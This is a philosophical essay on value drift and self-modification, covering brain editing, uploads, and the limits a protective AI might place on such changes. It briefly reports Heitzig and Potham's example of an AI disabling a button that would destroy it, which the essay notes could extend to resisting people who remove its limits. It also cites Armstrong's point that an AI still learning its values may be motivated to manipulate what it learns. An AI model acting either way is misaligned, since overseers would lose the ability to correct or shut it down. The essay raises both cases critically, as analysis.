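A person who expected her values to change could set a limit beforehand, but *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found signs that people don't expect this. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, asking some what they had been like ten years earlier and others what they would be like in ten years. They then compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. Both estimates cover the same decade of life, so they should roughly agree, but the younger group consistently expected less change than the older group reported. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people of all ages believe they have finally become who they will always be.

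In the part of the research closest to value drift, 2,717 participants rated the importance of ten basic values such as success, security and hedonism. The gap between predicted and remembered change narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. In another part, 7,130 people answered questions about their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and the name of their best friend. Again they expected fewer changes than older people remembered. Quoidbach's team chose these questions because people are unlikely to forget having had a different best friend.

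The obvious weakness of the study is that it relies on people's memories of what they used to be like. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe with data on how much people actually changed. The researchers did have some data of this kind for personality, from an earlier survey that tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52. In the new study, people's present and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, and their present and predicted personalities at 0.65. People therefore seem to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

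People answer questionnaires a little differently each time even when nothing about them has changed, so the figure of 0.52 exaggerates real change, and the predictions may have been less wrong than they appear. This comparison covered personality, not values, so the result for values still depends on people's memory.

Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can be sure she will change without knowing how. Suppose each of her five favourite things has a 30 per cent chance of being different in ten years. Her best prediction for each is "the same", so she gives that answer five times. But she should expect one or two changes, and the chance of at least one is 83 per cent. Her answers would look like an illusion even though she had reasoned perfectly. Quoidbach and colleagues had already partly met this objection by asking 1,163 other people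 how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and they found the gap there too.

*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Harris and Busseri, 2020) later followed a sample of American adults over time and found instead that most either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied that this analysis had focused on average trends and neglected individual differences, but Harris and Busseri disputed that. Life satisfaction is also not a value, since a person can become happier while caring about the same things.

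The illusion is probably real for some kinds of change, though smaller than the first paper suggested. That paper's participants, mostly women recruited through a television programme's website, were also predicting how they would change in ordinary life, without brain editing. An AI should not rely on Ruth to foresee her own drift. Before she makes any further requests, it could predict and describe to her the person she would probably be after twenty more.

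### A car that follows its own weather vane

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, extends the argument to a whole society. He assumes people succeed in building a superintelligence that wants whatever humans want. Such a machine could also help change what humans want, through persuasion tailored to each person, drugs that strengthen or weaken an appetite, genetic engineering or brain implants. Dearnaley compares this to bolting a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. The car's motion disturbs the air, so the vane partly responds to the car it is steering.

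An AI with a fixed goal normally has a reason to protect that goal, just as Gandhi has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to murder. But if the goal is to satisfy whatever values people have, the AI keeps the same goal when those values change, so protecting its goal doesn't require protecting their values. In an earlier essay, Dearnaley compares this to someone who wants to wear the latest fashions and replaces their clothes without giving up that goal. The AI might even prefer people whose values were simple and easy to satisfy.

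Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies a related danger. An AI that is still learning its values already has some, and these may motivate it to manipulate what it learns. He claims a full solution for agents that spread their confidence over several possible sets of values, but allows that this design may be too restrictive. Removing the motive would prevent deliberate steering but not drift, because an AI with no preference about how people's values change can still supply the means for those values to change in any direction.

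Systems with this kind of feedback can stabilize, move ever further in one direction, oscillate or wander unpredictably. Dearnaley thinks wandering is likely, and human values can vary in so many ways that a wandering society would probably never return to the values it started with. A result from probability theory supports this. A random walk on a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about a third, and it falls further with each added dimension. Human values presumably don't move at random, so the result applies only if nothing pulls them back. Our inherited nature seems to provide some of that pull at present, but Dearnaley worries that people will be able to edit that nature.

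Two of Dearnaley's examples show how attractive the early steps might be. In the first, psychopathy turns out to be largely genetic and 2 to 4 per cent of people have it. A large majority would probably support removing the genes responsible, and Dearnaley thinks he would too, with some unease. In the second, an edit makes people unable to dehumanise an enemy who has not dehumanised them first, which might end most wars. After the first change, an AI that followed human values would no longer take account of what psychopaths wanted, because there would be none.

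That can matter even if nobody's values change. In another of Alexander's examples, a country has 51 small religions, each followed by 1 per cent of the population, and the other 49 per cent are atheists who hate religion. The followers of one religion don't object when the government bans three others that they dislike. The remaining believers then make up only 48 per cent, and the atheists can ban their religions as well.

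Dearnaley gives human values a roughly 50 per cent chance of eventually changing beyond recognition. This is a personal guess with no calculation behind it. He would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars, because different groups' values would drift in different directions and some groups might keep what others lost. But he expects people to change themselves much faster than they can travel between stars.

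### Would the AI see it coming?

One commenter asked whether a superintelligence would really do nothing while the future became worthless. The commenter suggested that it could at least cure diseases, stop anyone from building another superintelligence and then switch itself off. Dearnaley replied that an aligned AI serves the people who are alive at the time. If they think carefully and decide to change themselves, it should help them decide wisely, carry out the change and then serve the people they have become. He compared an AI that stayed loyal to the generation that built it to a company that still made the products of fifty years ago.

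Foresight alone doesn't answer Dearnaley, since an AI can predict an outcome perfectly and have no reason to prevent it. A better reply for the commenter would be that people alive now also have wishes about the distant future, and many would object if the AI showed them the forecast. An AI that served them would have to give that objection some weight while they were still there to make it. Dearnaley accepts that the problem can probably be solved if people think about it before they build the AI, but he doubts that they will. He also doubts that later generations would have a reason to restore values they no longer held.

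The same commenter distinguished changes in terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, from changes in instrumental values, the things she wants as a means to something else. Learning more about the world improves instrumental values, and the commenter saw nothing wrong with that. Terminal values change for other reasons, some of them random, and the commenter thought this was almost always bad by the standards of the person who holds them. The remedy would be to keep terminal values from changing as soon as a superintelligence exists.

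Dearnaley answered that human values don't divide neatly into means and ends. Thirst helps keep us alive, but we also want to quench it for its own sake. People also pay hundreds of dollars a month for drugs that reduce their hunger. The commenter saw this as an ordinary trade of some pleasure now for better health later. Dearnaley then pointed to Christians who want to become better Christians for its own sake, so one of their terminal values is to change their terminal values.

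The distinction is useful when someone can tell which kind of value is involved. Ruth may not know whether she wanted to beat the landlord for its own sake or only because her neighbours were ill. An AI that locked in her "terminal" values would have to decide for her which kind this was, and any mistake would be permanent.

Another reader expected drift to stop once people had resolved the contradictions in their moral views. Dearnaley replied that values also change with fashion, for no good reason. Today a craze usually fades, and people return to what human nature inclines them to like. In a society that could edit its genes, a craze for blue cheese could become an inborn love of it that parents passed on to their children, and the next craze would start from that altered human nature.

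### Moral progress also looks like drift

People who lived before a moral change would often have called it a loss. In the discussion of Armstrong's story, Lukas Gloor imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because someone would next demand them for women. His prediction would have been fairly accurate, but it was a terrible reason to oppose those rights. Imposing an 80 per cent floor on European values in 1750 might have prevented both reforms.

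Another participant compared a person who fears her improved successor to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and set out to solve "the problem of growing up". One reply is that many adults do their paperwork so they can stop thinking about it and enjoy themselves. If so, growing up changes people's means more than their ends, and the children overestimated how much values change because they looked at behaviour.

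These examples show that distance from the original is not a harm in itself, but not that drift tends to be progress. We judge the abolition of slavery by our own values, and any successors would judge their history by theirs. A Gandhi with 5 per cent of his pacifism left could say the pills had gradually freed him from squeamishness. His approval would count for very little, for the same reason as the gratitude of someone who had swallowed the pill in Ruth's tea.

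The two histories differ in what changed people's values. The man in 1750 held false beliefs about the people he excluded. Evidence could correct these beliefs, and the people he excluded could argue back. Gandhi learns nothing from the pills, which lower his reluctance directly. This fits the distinction that *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* draws between legitimate and illegitimate changes, although real changes will often mix the two. People abandon old prejudices partly because of good arguments and partly because their friends have done so.

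Gloor thought the original self should have no veto over the endpoint until it had gone through all the arguments that lead there, because its own values may imply conclusions it would find absurd without those arguments. This is a fair condition, but it makes any comparison with the original much harder, because the AI can't just describe the final values to Ruth the campaigner and record her reaction.

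Armstrong suspected that it would be a bad sign if people who started from very different values all ended up in the same place. If many starting points lead to very few endpoints, the process may be determining the result, with the original values contributing little. When a reader suggested that objective morality might exist, Armstrong gave the example of ten trillion starting points leading to a thousand endpoints. He thought that pattern would rule out a single moral truth and show that the process was flawed. Another reader disagreed because there may be fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. Convergence therefore doesn't show whether a series of changes was progress, and an AI would still have to examine how each change came about.

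### Stopping points, comparisons and slow growth

A stopping point is the simplest protection, because the AI only has to count edits and needs no theory of what Ruth values. But five edits that made her kinder would use up the limit as fast as five that made her cruel, and the AI would also need a rule about size so that one large edit couldn't pass as a single step. A reader of Armstrong's story proposed a limit of two or three steps between a person and the improved self whom an AI consults on her behalf, and would let the improved self raise or lower that limit later. Letting the improved self change the limit brings back Gandhi's problem, because the 95 per cent Gandhi would then decide how many pills are too many.

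Comparing later selves with the original would catch lost values that counting the changes would miss. Another reader suggested keeping the first self and requiring each successor to make its case to him before the series could continue. Someone else proposed a simulated debate between the first self and the last, with the AI correcting both on the facts. The worry was that the last self might win by hypnosis or clever manipulation, and might even consider this an acceptable way to communicate with a simpler mind. Hackenburg's experiments make that worry more concrete because they show that current AI systems can already change people's opinions without hypnosis.

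It is also unclear what form the original would take while she waited. A running copy of Ruth could consider an argument, which a written record of her values could not, but the copy would be a person with her own life, and the arguments would change her too. The AI could reset her after every hearing so that earlier arguments didn't affect her judgment, but she would then spend her existence in hearings, remembering none of the previous ones.

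Dearnaley considers a version of this for society, in which the AI penalizes movement away from the values people held just before superintelligence arrived. He finds it presumptuous, because it would preserve the prejudices of one generation and give it what he calls a posthumous veto. He tentatively suggests a looser rule, under which the AI would give weight only to values that could belong to a species able to survive in the wild with Stone Age tools, and would disregard almost any that people had installed with implants. Human nature could then still change, within limits. But an AI with this rule would probably ignore an implanted love of mathematics in Ruth while respecting the same love in someone born with a gift for it. The ability to survive in the wild is also a strange condition for having one's wishes count, and an uploaded mind might find it particularly hard to accept.

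The remaining option is to let people change as much as they like, but slowly enough to understand each change. Ruth would take a step only when she understood what it would do to her, and she would live with it for a while before asking for another. She could catch mistakes while they were small, and her friends would have time to tell her what they had noticed. Slow change resembles the way people already change between twenty and seventy, which few of them consider a catastrophe, and it still allows moral progress.

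Making changes slowly delays drift but doesn't prevent it. In the 99 per cent model, a person who took one step a year would fall below 80 per cent after 23 years and reach 37 per cent after a century. With one step every ten years, she would reach 37 per cent after a thousand years, which is not long for someone who uploaded herself to finish a proof. Dearnaley makes the same criticism of averaging human values over a long period, since the average eventually follows the values as they change. Understanding each step doesn't prevent drift either, since Gandhi understood every pill he took and his values still changed.

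Understanding would help more if it covered the whole path. At a point Ruth had chosen at the start, such as the 80 per cent mark, the AI could show her how far the last twenty steps had taken her, in which direction, and where twenty more would probably lead. It could also give her a letter that the campaigner had written for that moment. She would still be free to continue. The letter would influence her most if she read it early, because once she had drifted far enough, she might find it only of historical interest.

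## Limits a protective AI could set on self-transformation

The campaigner's letter gives Ruth information and leaves the decision to her. A protective AI could go further by making her wait, asking her again, letting her try a change before making it permanent, keeping a copy of her as she was, or refusing to help. These limits guard against different mistakes, but they all burden a person who isn't making a mistake.

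| Limit | Mistake it guards against | Cost to someone who is sure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Not knowing what the procedure does | A little time, and perhaps unwelcome news |
| Waiting period | A passing mood, or pressure from someone else | Delay, which matters a lot if she is dying |
| Repeated confirmation | A slip, such as a badly worded order | More delay, and more chances to slip |
| Trial period with restoration | A wrong guess about what the new life is like | Losing the new life for a while after she has come to like it |
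| Stored copy of the original | Harm that appears long after the change | Storage, and the risk that someone else runs the copy |
| Refusal | A loss that the person could never ask anyone to repair | Everything she wanted from the change |

### Warnings and waiting

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that if the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn the man, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, others should warn him and let him decide. Most of Ruth's requests are like the second case, since the AI can describe the risks but cannot say that she would regret the result.

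A waiting period might help a person who understands the procedure perfectly but is having a terrible month, when more information would not. If the moods that lead people to ask for drastic edits have an even chance of lifting in any fortnight, an eight-week wait would outlast about 94 per cent of them. Someone who expects to live for centuries loses almost nothing by waiting that long, but a woman with a month to live who wants to be uploaded would lose her only chance. The AI should therefore shorten the wait when the delay would rule out the procedure altogether.

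### How many times to ask

Heitzig and Potham worked out how often an AI should ask before it obeys an order. In their example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and each time she speaks there is a chance ε (epsilon) that she says the wrong thing. The AI commits to acting once it has heard the same order k times in a row, counting the first order and k − 1 confirmations. If she fails to confirm, the process starts again. Each request takes one time step, and the human discount factor γ (gamma) applies to every step.

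In any round, she gives the right order every time with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and the wrong order every time with probability εᵏ. Otherwise the round fails, with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ. Adding up all the rounds in which she might succeed gives her discounted chance of getting what she wants:

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏq)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10 per cent, the formula gives these results:

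| Requests (k) | Chance that the AI does the wrong thing | Average number of steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best number is 2, so the AI asks her to confirm once. When γ is close to 1, the best number is approximately

k ≈ ln(1 − γ) / ln ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. At this k, the chance of making the same mistake every time (εᵏ) equals the share of value lost by waiting one more step (1 − γ). In the example, both are 0.01 when k is 2.

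A more patient person should expect more questions. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year and one request a day, the best number of requests is four. If γ is still 0.99 but she makes a mistake only 1 per cent of the time, the AI should simply obey. More mistakes call for more requests, up to a point. The best number is three when she makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time, but it falls back to one at 49 per cent, because she is then about as likely to spoil a correct order as to catch a wrong one.

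The result assumes that there is one person, that her goal never changes, and that each slip is independent of the others. Heitzig and Potham also assume that the AI cares only about her present power. This leaves out another reason they describe for the AI to wait, which is that a person keeps the power to choose until the AI carries out an irreversible order. An AI that looked further ahead might keep asking for longer than she would like, though they expect it to obey eventually because otherwise she could never attain her goal.

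Requiring repeated requests catches slips because each slip is independent of the others. Someone who says "A" by accident will probably say "B" the next time. But if 5 in every 100 people who ask for a procedure have a lasting misunderstanding of it, extra requests will not catch them, because they will confirm the order as reliably as everyone else.

A change of values isn't a slip either, since the campaigner sincerely wants to love mathematics and will say so as often as the AI asks. If the change is a mistake, that is because of what she will value or stop valuing afterwards, which the model leaves out because it ends when the AI obeys.

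### Trials, and faults that appear late

A trial could reveal some of what the campaigner cannot foresee. The AI could give Ruth a love of mathematics that wears off after a month, and make it permanent only if she asks for it both during the trial and afterwards. The second request is better evidence because the edit has worn off by then. Ending the trial is hard on a successor who wants to stay as she is, which is a reason to keep it short, so that it ends before she has built a life around the change. No trial is possible for an upload that destroys the brain.

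A month may also be too short to reveal the damage. Yudkowsky has argued that editing a brain is far more dangerous than many enthusiasts suppose, because evolution never tested how each part works when the others are changed. His example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People who have it often talk early and fluently, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, but they may never learn basic arithmetic. Drawing on Terrence Deacon's work on brain evolution, he attributes this to frontal lobes that stay intact while the rest of the brain is reduced, so that their signals dominate. Enlarging someone's frontal lobes to make them cleverer might produce a similar imbalance.

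Even Ruth's better memory could have a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky cites Nick Bostrom's suggestion to ask why evolution hasn't already made an easy improvement. If more of the brain chemical acetylcholine improved memory and did no harm, the brain would probably make more of it already. Yudkowsky also warns that a successful edit may leave the brain less able to tolerate the next one, that some kinds of madness might take time to appear, and that a person might not notice her goals shifting slightly with each edit.

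A genetic disorder is weak evidence about what careful brain surgery would do. Yudkowsky himself thinks a sufficiently capable AI could change one part of a brain and adjust everything that depends on it. His warning applies mainly to people who edit themselves by trial and error, but an imperfect AI would also need a way to undo its changes years later.

### Whether a stored original has a claim to return

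A stored copy of Ruth would allow this. For an upload, making one might be as routine as saving a file.

If the mathematician breaks down mentally in her third year, she can ask to return to the stored version. The AI should treat this as another self-modification, with the usual warnings and waiting period, because it would erase three years of her life. If she is too damaged to decide, somebody must ask on her behalf. The campaigner could have named that person before the change, as some people do in a self-binding directive. Friends who merely miss the old Ruth should not have this power. The relatives in Strohminger and Nichols's research often felt that a patient had become someone else, and a similar feeling could lead Ruth's friends to demand that the AI replace a healthy woman with the stored version.

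It is harder to decide what the stored campaigner is owed if the mathematician is well and wants to stay as she is. A file that isn't running feels nothing, which suggests that it has no claim. A patient under a general anaesthetic feels nothing either, and her doctors must still wake her, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because Ruth is already awake if the mathematician is the same person as the campaigner. If she isn't, the campaigner may have ended, and theories of identity disagree about whether running the file would bring her back.

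A promise would give the stored campaigner a better claim. Suppose she accepted the edit only because the AI promised to run the copy in fifty years. The AI could keep that promise without changing the mathematician's mind by running the copy as a separate person. The campaigner cannot invoke the promise while she is a file, so the AI or a trustee would have to act on her written instructions. The mathematician could not cancel those instructions just because she would prefer to be the only Ruth.

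This would be a strange way to rescue the campaigner, because she would wake to find that the landlord was dead and the tenants had moved away. If the AI stored a copy before each of a hundred edits and promised to run them all, it would eventually create a hundred more Ruths, many of them nearly identical. It would be more sensible to store several copies but promise to run only one, which she would choose at the start. The mathematician also has a legitimate interest in how the AI keeps the file, because it contains her memories up to the edit, including other people's secrets. A thief could also run it and do whatever he liked to the woman who woke up.

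### Refusing changes that end agency

All the limits so far let a determined person have what she asked for in the end. Refusal does not, and the best-known argument for refusing someone in the name of her own freedom is Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. He thought the law should treat the contract as void, for these reasons:

1. We let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and a voluntary choice is evidence that they find the result desirable, or at least bearable.
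2. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in one act.
3. He therefore defeats the purpose for which we let him decide what to do with himself.

Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

If a loss of future freedom were enough to justify refusal, an AI could refuse almost anything important. Having a child, being sterilised or spending ten years training as a surgeon all close options, some of them permanently. Mill saw this problem and replied that life constantly requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom, but never to give it up altogether. With that qualification, the argument covers a woman who would never again choose anything for herself, but not one who leaves campaigning to take up mathematics. It also fails to cover someone who signs away nearly all her freedom but keeps a trivial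 choice, such as what to eat for breakfast.

Mill argued that courts should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, which leaves him free to leave. This remedy doesn't work for brain editing, because an edit takes effect without a court's help. The AI would have to refuse the edit beforehand, based on a prediction of what it would do.

Suppose the landlord offers Ruth a fortune to accept an edit that would make her obey him in everything and never want to stop. The case for the AI to refuse is very strong. Ruth could still plan and act, but all her goals would come from him. Nobody could find out whether she wanted to be released, because he could tell her what to answer. Unlike a nun who takes a vow of obedience but can still leave the convent, she would have no way out. The tenants also have an interest in the AI's refusal, since people who cannot disobey would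 be useful to anyone who wanted power over others.

Permanent bliss might or might not destroy a person's agency. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, suggests that some minds might be happier than any human and still respond properly to the world, guided by greater and lesser pleasure as we are by pleasure and pain. Such a mind could keep its agency, so the AI would have no reason to refuse the edit on those grounds. But if an edit made Ruth equally content whatever happened, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and she would never ask anyone to reverse it.

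*Optimizing for Agency?*, a question posted on LessWrong, sketches a superintelligence that helps people do whatever they want but prevents them from reducing anyone else's agency. Forbidding people to reduce their own agency would rule out sleep, so the proposal lets them give it up voluntarily, either temporarily by sleeping or permanently by dying. But the AI could intervene if it judged that someone had lost agency to addiction.

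The two permissions conflict when someone chooses addiction with a clear head. Many addicts want to stop, and removing a craving at their request is not troubling. But if a sober and well-informed woman asks for a drug that will leave her wanting nothing else, the AI should supply it under the rule about voluntary loss, then undo her choice under the rule about addiction. The AI could avoid this by supplying the drug only if it could suspend the craving at agreed times and ask her whether she wanted to continue. The Parkinson's patient who chose to live with mania had a similar safeguard, because his doctors could still turn the stimulation down.

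Death ends agency more completely than addiction does, but refusing a request to die is harder to justify. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery concerns someone who goes on living in another's power, which a dead person does not. An AI that never let anyone die would force some people to go on living against their will. If someone asks to die after living 500 years, the AI should check for illness, pressure from others and passing despair, make her wait, and ask again. If she still wants to die, it should let her, and it shouldn't keep a copy of her to run later unless she agrees.

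These cases suggest a fairly narrow rule. The AI should refuse a change that would leave a living person permanently unable to form goals of her own or to want the change reversed. This rules out the landlord's edit, the flat kind of bliss, and any addiction that nobody could suspend. It allows death and all of Ruth's requests.

### Whether to refuse radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would set a much stricter limit. He accepts some moderate enhancement, which raises an ability to within or close to the present human range, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes an ability far beyond that range. He illustrates the danger with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds. The victims keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values, which they can no longer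 question, and start converting everyone else.

Agar grants that radically enhanced scientists might cure cancer, but he thinks they would lose something valuable in itself, such as Garry Kasparov's experience of developing his chess talent over many years. A player with a chip as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, would miss that experience. The reviewer replies that brilliant people would find problems hard enough for them. He adds that Romans who feared the early Christians, and segregationists who feared integration, might have seen the converts in their own time as body snatchers.

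Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's end* that the value of an experience is relative to a species, which gives humans a strong reason to remain human. Bronstein (2010) agrees in *Book review* that there is little basis for expecting posthumans to share our pleasures, since few humans enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair as chimpanzees do. Agar also wants supporters of radical enhancement to show that good outcomes are very probable before anyone proceeds. This demand is sensible for irreversible changes, but for reversible ones it would forbid the trials that might supply the evidence.

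Bostrom argues the opposite, that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. He defines a posthuman as someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity exceeds anything a human could reach without new technology. As evidence, he cites the preferences of the people best placed to judge: talented musicians seem to want more musical ability at least as much as other people do, and most very old people want to go on living. In one study he cites, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any time in their present state for a shorter life in excellent health. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley that has never seen the land outside it and has no good reason to assume that land is worthless.

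Bostrom doesn't present this argument as a proof, and it is weaker when values change. Growing old gives people experience of old age, but an edit can also make people approve of the result, as the approval pill does.

He lists conditions under which a person would most clearly remain herself while becoming posthuman. She gains abilities without losing her old ones, which she can still use from time to time. The change is gradual, and she chooses each step freely and competently. She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change fits the story of her life as she understands it.

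For Ruth, these conditions are more useful than Agar's limit. His limit might rule out a thousand-year life as an upload, but it would allow a milder temper and a love of mathematics, since plenty of humans have both. Under Bostrom's conditions, the new ambitions need the most care, because they replace a basic desire and she may lose the friendships she made in the campaign. An AI could use the conditions to decide how long a waiting period or trial should last, without refusing any of the changes. Bostrom warns against holding technology to a stricter standard than emigration or religious conversion. That seems fair when the amount of change is similar, but a technological change may be harder to undo than a conversion, since a convert who loses her faith can usually leave the church.

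### Changes the AI doesn't mention

An AI could also limit self-transformation by not telling people what is possible. Yudkowsky's *Devil's Offers* criticises the society in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where superintelligent machines will carry out almost any edit an adult wants. If people harm only themselves, no one may cure them against their will, so one rash moment could permanently destroy their memory or judgement. Yudkowsky objects that people would need strong willpower every day of their lives, which may not be much fun. He once thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options, but later thought it might do better to withhold some.

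Yudkowsky suggests making people do the most dangerous things without help. Someone who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centres would have to learn the neuroscience first, and for really dangerous edits they might have to make the discoveries themselves, without textbooks. He hopes that anyone clever enough to do this would be wise enough not to. But a gifted neuroscientist can be reckless, and a person in despair may be unable to study. The rule would also push determined people into the amateur brain editing that Yudkowsky considers so dangerous.

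Heitzig and Potham's AI would limit its offers for a different reason: people choose less reliably from a long menu. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the values used earlier, it would offer about 19 options. Somebody still has to decide which 19, and Ruth cannot ask for a procedure she has never heard of. The AI could keep a complete list that anyone may consult, but recommend options from it only if she asks for advice.

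### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as believing that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements to use on themselves. An AI that makes Ruth wait, questions her again or turns her down limits that discretion, which seems especially hard to justify when the AI's purpose is to protect her agency.

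Yudkowsky answers that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for failing to offer them a trip into space. But nobody chose how gravity works, and it applies to everyone in the same way. The AI would be making a decision about Ruth in particular, and it could decide differently. If the AI were the only source of the procedure, its refusal to help would also have the same effect as a ban.

The better reply distinguishes refusal from the other limits. With warnings, waiting periods and trials, the AI checks that Ruth's request is informed and settled, and then she gets what she wants. If she is already sure, the checks delay her. That is still an imposition, but doctors require something similar before major surgery, and few people think it takes the decision away from the patient.

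Refusal does overrule her. The defence is that her right to run her own life is worth protecting for as long as she lives. We can usually let people make terrible choices because they can learn from them and try something else. The landlord's edit would leave a living woman permanently unable to do that, and she would bear the consequences for much longer than the campaigner spent deciding. The AI can therefore refuse out of concern for the same right the objector appeals to. This defence does not cover changes the AI merely thinks unwise, so it supports only a very short list of refusals.

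The AI should not control that list. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI can disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. For most of the values they consider, it disables the destroy button, because losing its help forever would leave people with less power. An AI that reasoned this way might also resist people who wanted to remove its limits. People should therefore be able to amend the list, and the AI should commit to it in advance. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simplified case with one perfectly rational person, the AI loses nothing by binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains, because the person can plan better when she knows what it will do.

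Parents can justify restricting a child partly because the child will grow up. An AI that restricts adults needs some equivalent, such as a right to have human judges reconsider a refusal every few years. Even with that right, a woman who has wanted unchanging bliss for a century and understands exactly what it would do to her will have a real grievance if she loses every appeal.

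## When whole populations modify themselves

The woman who wants unchanging bliss would mostly be changing her own life, but when millions of people edit themselves, they also change the conditions under which everyone else chooses. An AI could confirm that every request was informed and settled, and still help build a society that hardly any of the people who made them wanted.

### The cost of declining

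Suppose Ruth and a colleague, Omar, apply for the same promotion, which each of them values at 10 points. The AI offers both an edit that removes every interest outside school. Anyone with the edit will beat anyone without it, and two evenly matched candidates have an equal chance. Each would count the lost interests as a cost of 3 points. Their expected scores are:

| | Omar declines | Omar accepts |
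|---|---|---|
| Ruth declines | Ruth 5, Omar 5 | Ruth 0, Omar 7 |
| Ruth accepts | Ruth 7, Omar 0 | Ruth 2, Omar 2 |

Ruth does better by accepting the edit whether or not Omar accepts it, and the same is true for him. Both therefore accept and get 2 points each, although they would have got 5 each if both had declined. Nobody lied to them or threatened them, and an AI serving only one of them would recommend the edit. They need an agreement that binds them both, which neither can make alone.

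The result would be less wasteful if the edit also made them better teachers, because their pupils would gain. But even useful enhancements make it harder to decline. If nine in ten teachers never forgot a pupil's difficulties, Ruth could keep her old memory, but she would probably never get another job.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect people to face pressure to modify themselves from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family. They particularly worry about edits that create extreme loyalty to a faction, since rival groups might keep trying to outdo one another's commitment. Ruth's fellow campaigners could start such a contest with good intentions. If several of them made their opposition to the landlord permanent, to prove he could never buy them off, a member who could still change her mind would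 look unreliable. She could refuse the edit, but she might lose most of her friends.

People already take jobs and move to other cities under this kind of pressure, and we usually accept that they consented. An edit is different because it can also remove whatever made the person object to it.

### An economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers how competition might affect uploads. He imagines that someone offers to pay an uploaded contract lawyer for a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own computer. The copies can reason in the same way, so copying continues until wages fall to the minimum. Even if most lawyers refused,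 a few willing ones would be enough to bring the wage for contract law down to about the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large share of the profession could then be copies of one woman.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the wage for each type of job as the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training costs £100,000 and 10,000 copies share it, each has to earn back only £10. A biological lawyer has to earn back the whole amount and also pay for food and rent.

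Values would change as well. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that human children take so long to produce that economic growth can outpace natural selection, whereas a copy of an upload is ready to work at once. Suppose half of a population of uploads spend their evenings on music, while the other half have edited out their love of it and leave 1 per cent more copies in each generation. After 500 generations, 99.3 per cent of the population will have no interest in music, even if nobody wanted this result. Bostrom and Shulman warn that under unregulated evolution, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and electorates.

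Selection could also weaken the wish to go on living. In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, most uploads are temporary copies that are deleted after finishing a short task. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains why this would be productive. An employer could store a worker's mind at its most alert and start a fresh copy for each short task. An upload who objected to deletion would be less useful, and she might ask the AI to remove the objection so that she could find work.

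The economist Bryan Caplan objects (Econlib, 2016) that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. He expects them to choose humble workaholics with little personal life, so he thinks Hanson is wrong to predict uploads' behavior from that of people in general. If Caplan is right, Hanson's forecast is less reliable, but the prospects for agency are worse. Caplan also considers it far-fetched to expect the economy to double every month, because regulation, land and natural resources would slow it down. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson himself puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

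A bigger limitation is that Hanson assumes uploads arrive before human-level AI, which keeps human minds worth employing. If a superintelligence comes first, it can do jobs such as contract law itself, and few people would need to edit themselves to earn a living. People would still compete for influence and admiration, and eventually for energy and space, and those who most wanted copies of themselves would still become the most numerous. Hanson's argument about selection therefore applies better to a world with a superintelligence than his argument about wages does.

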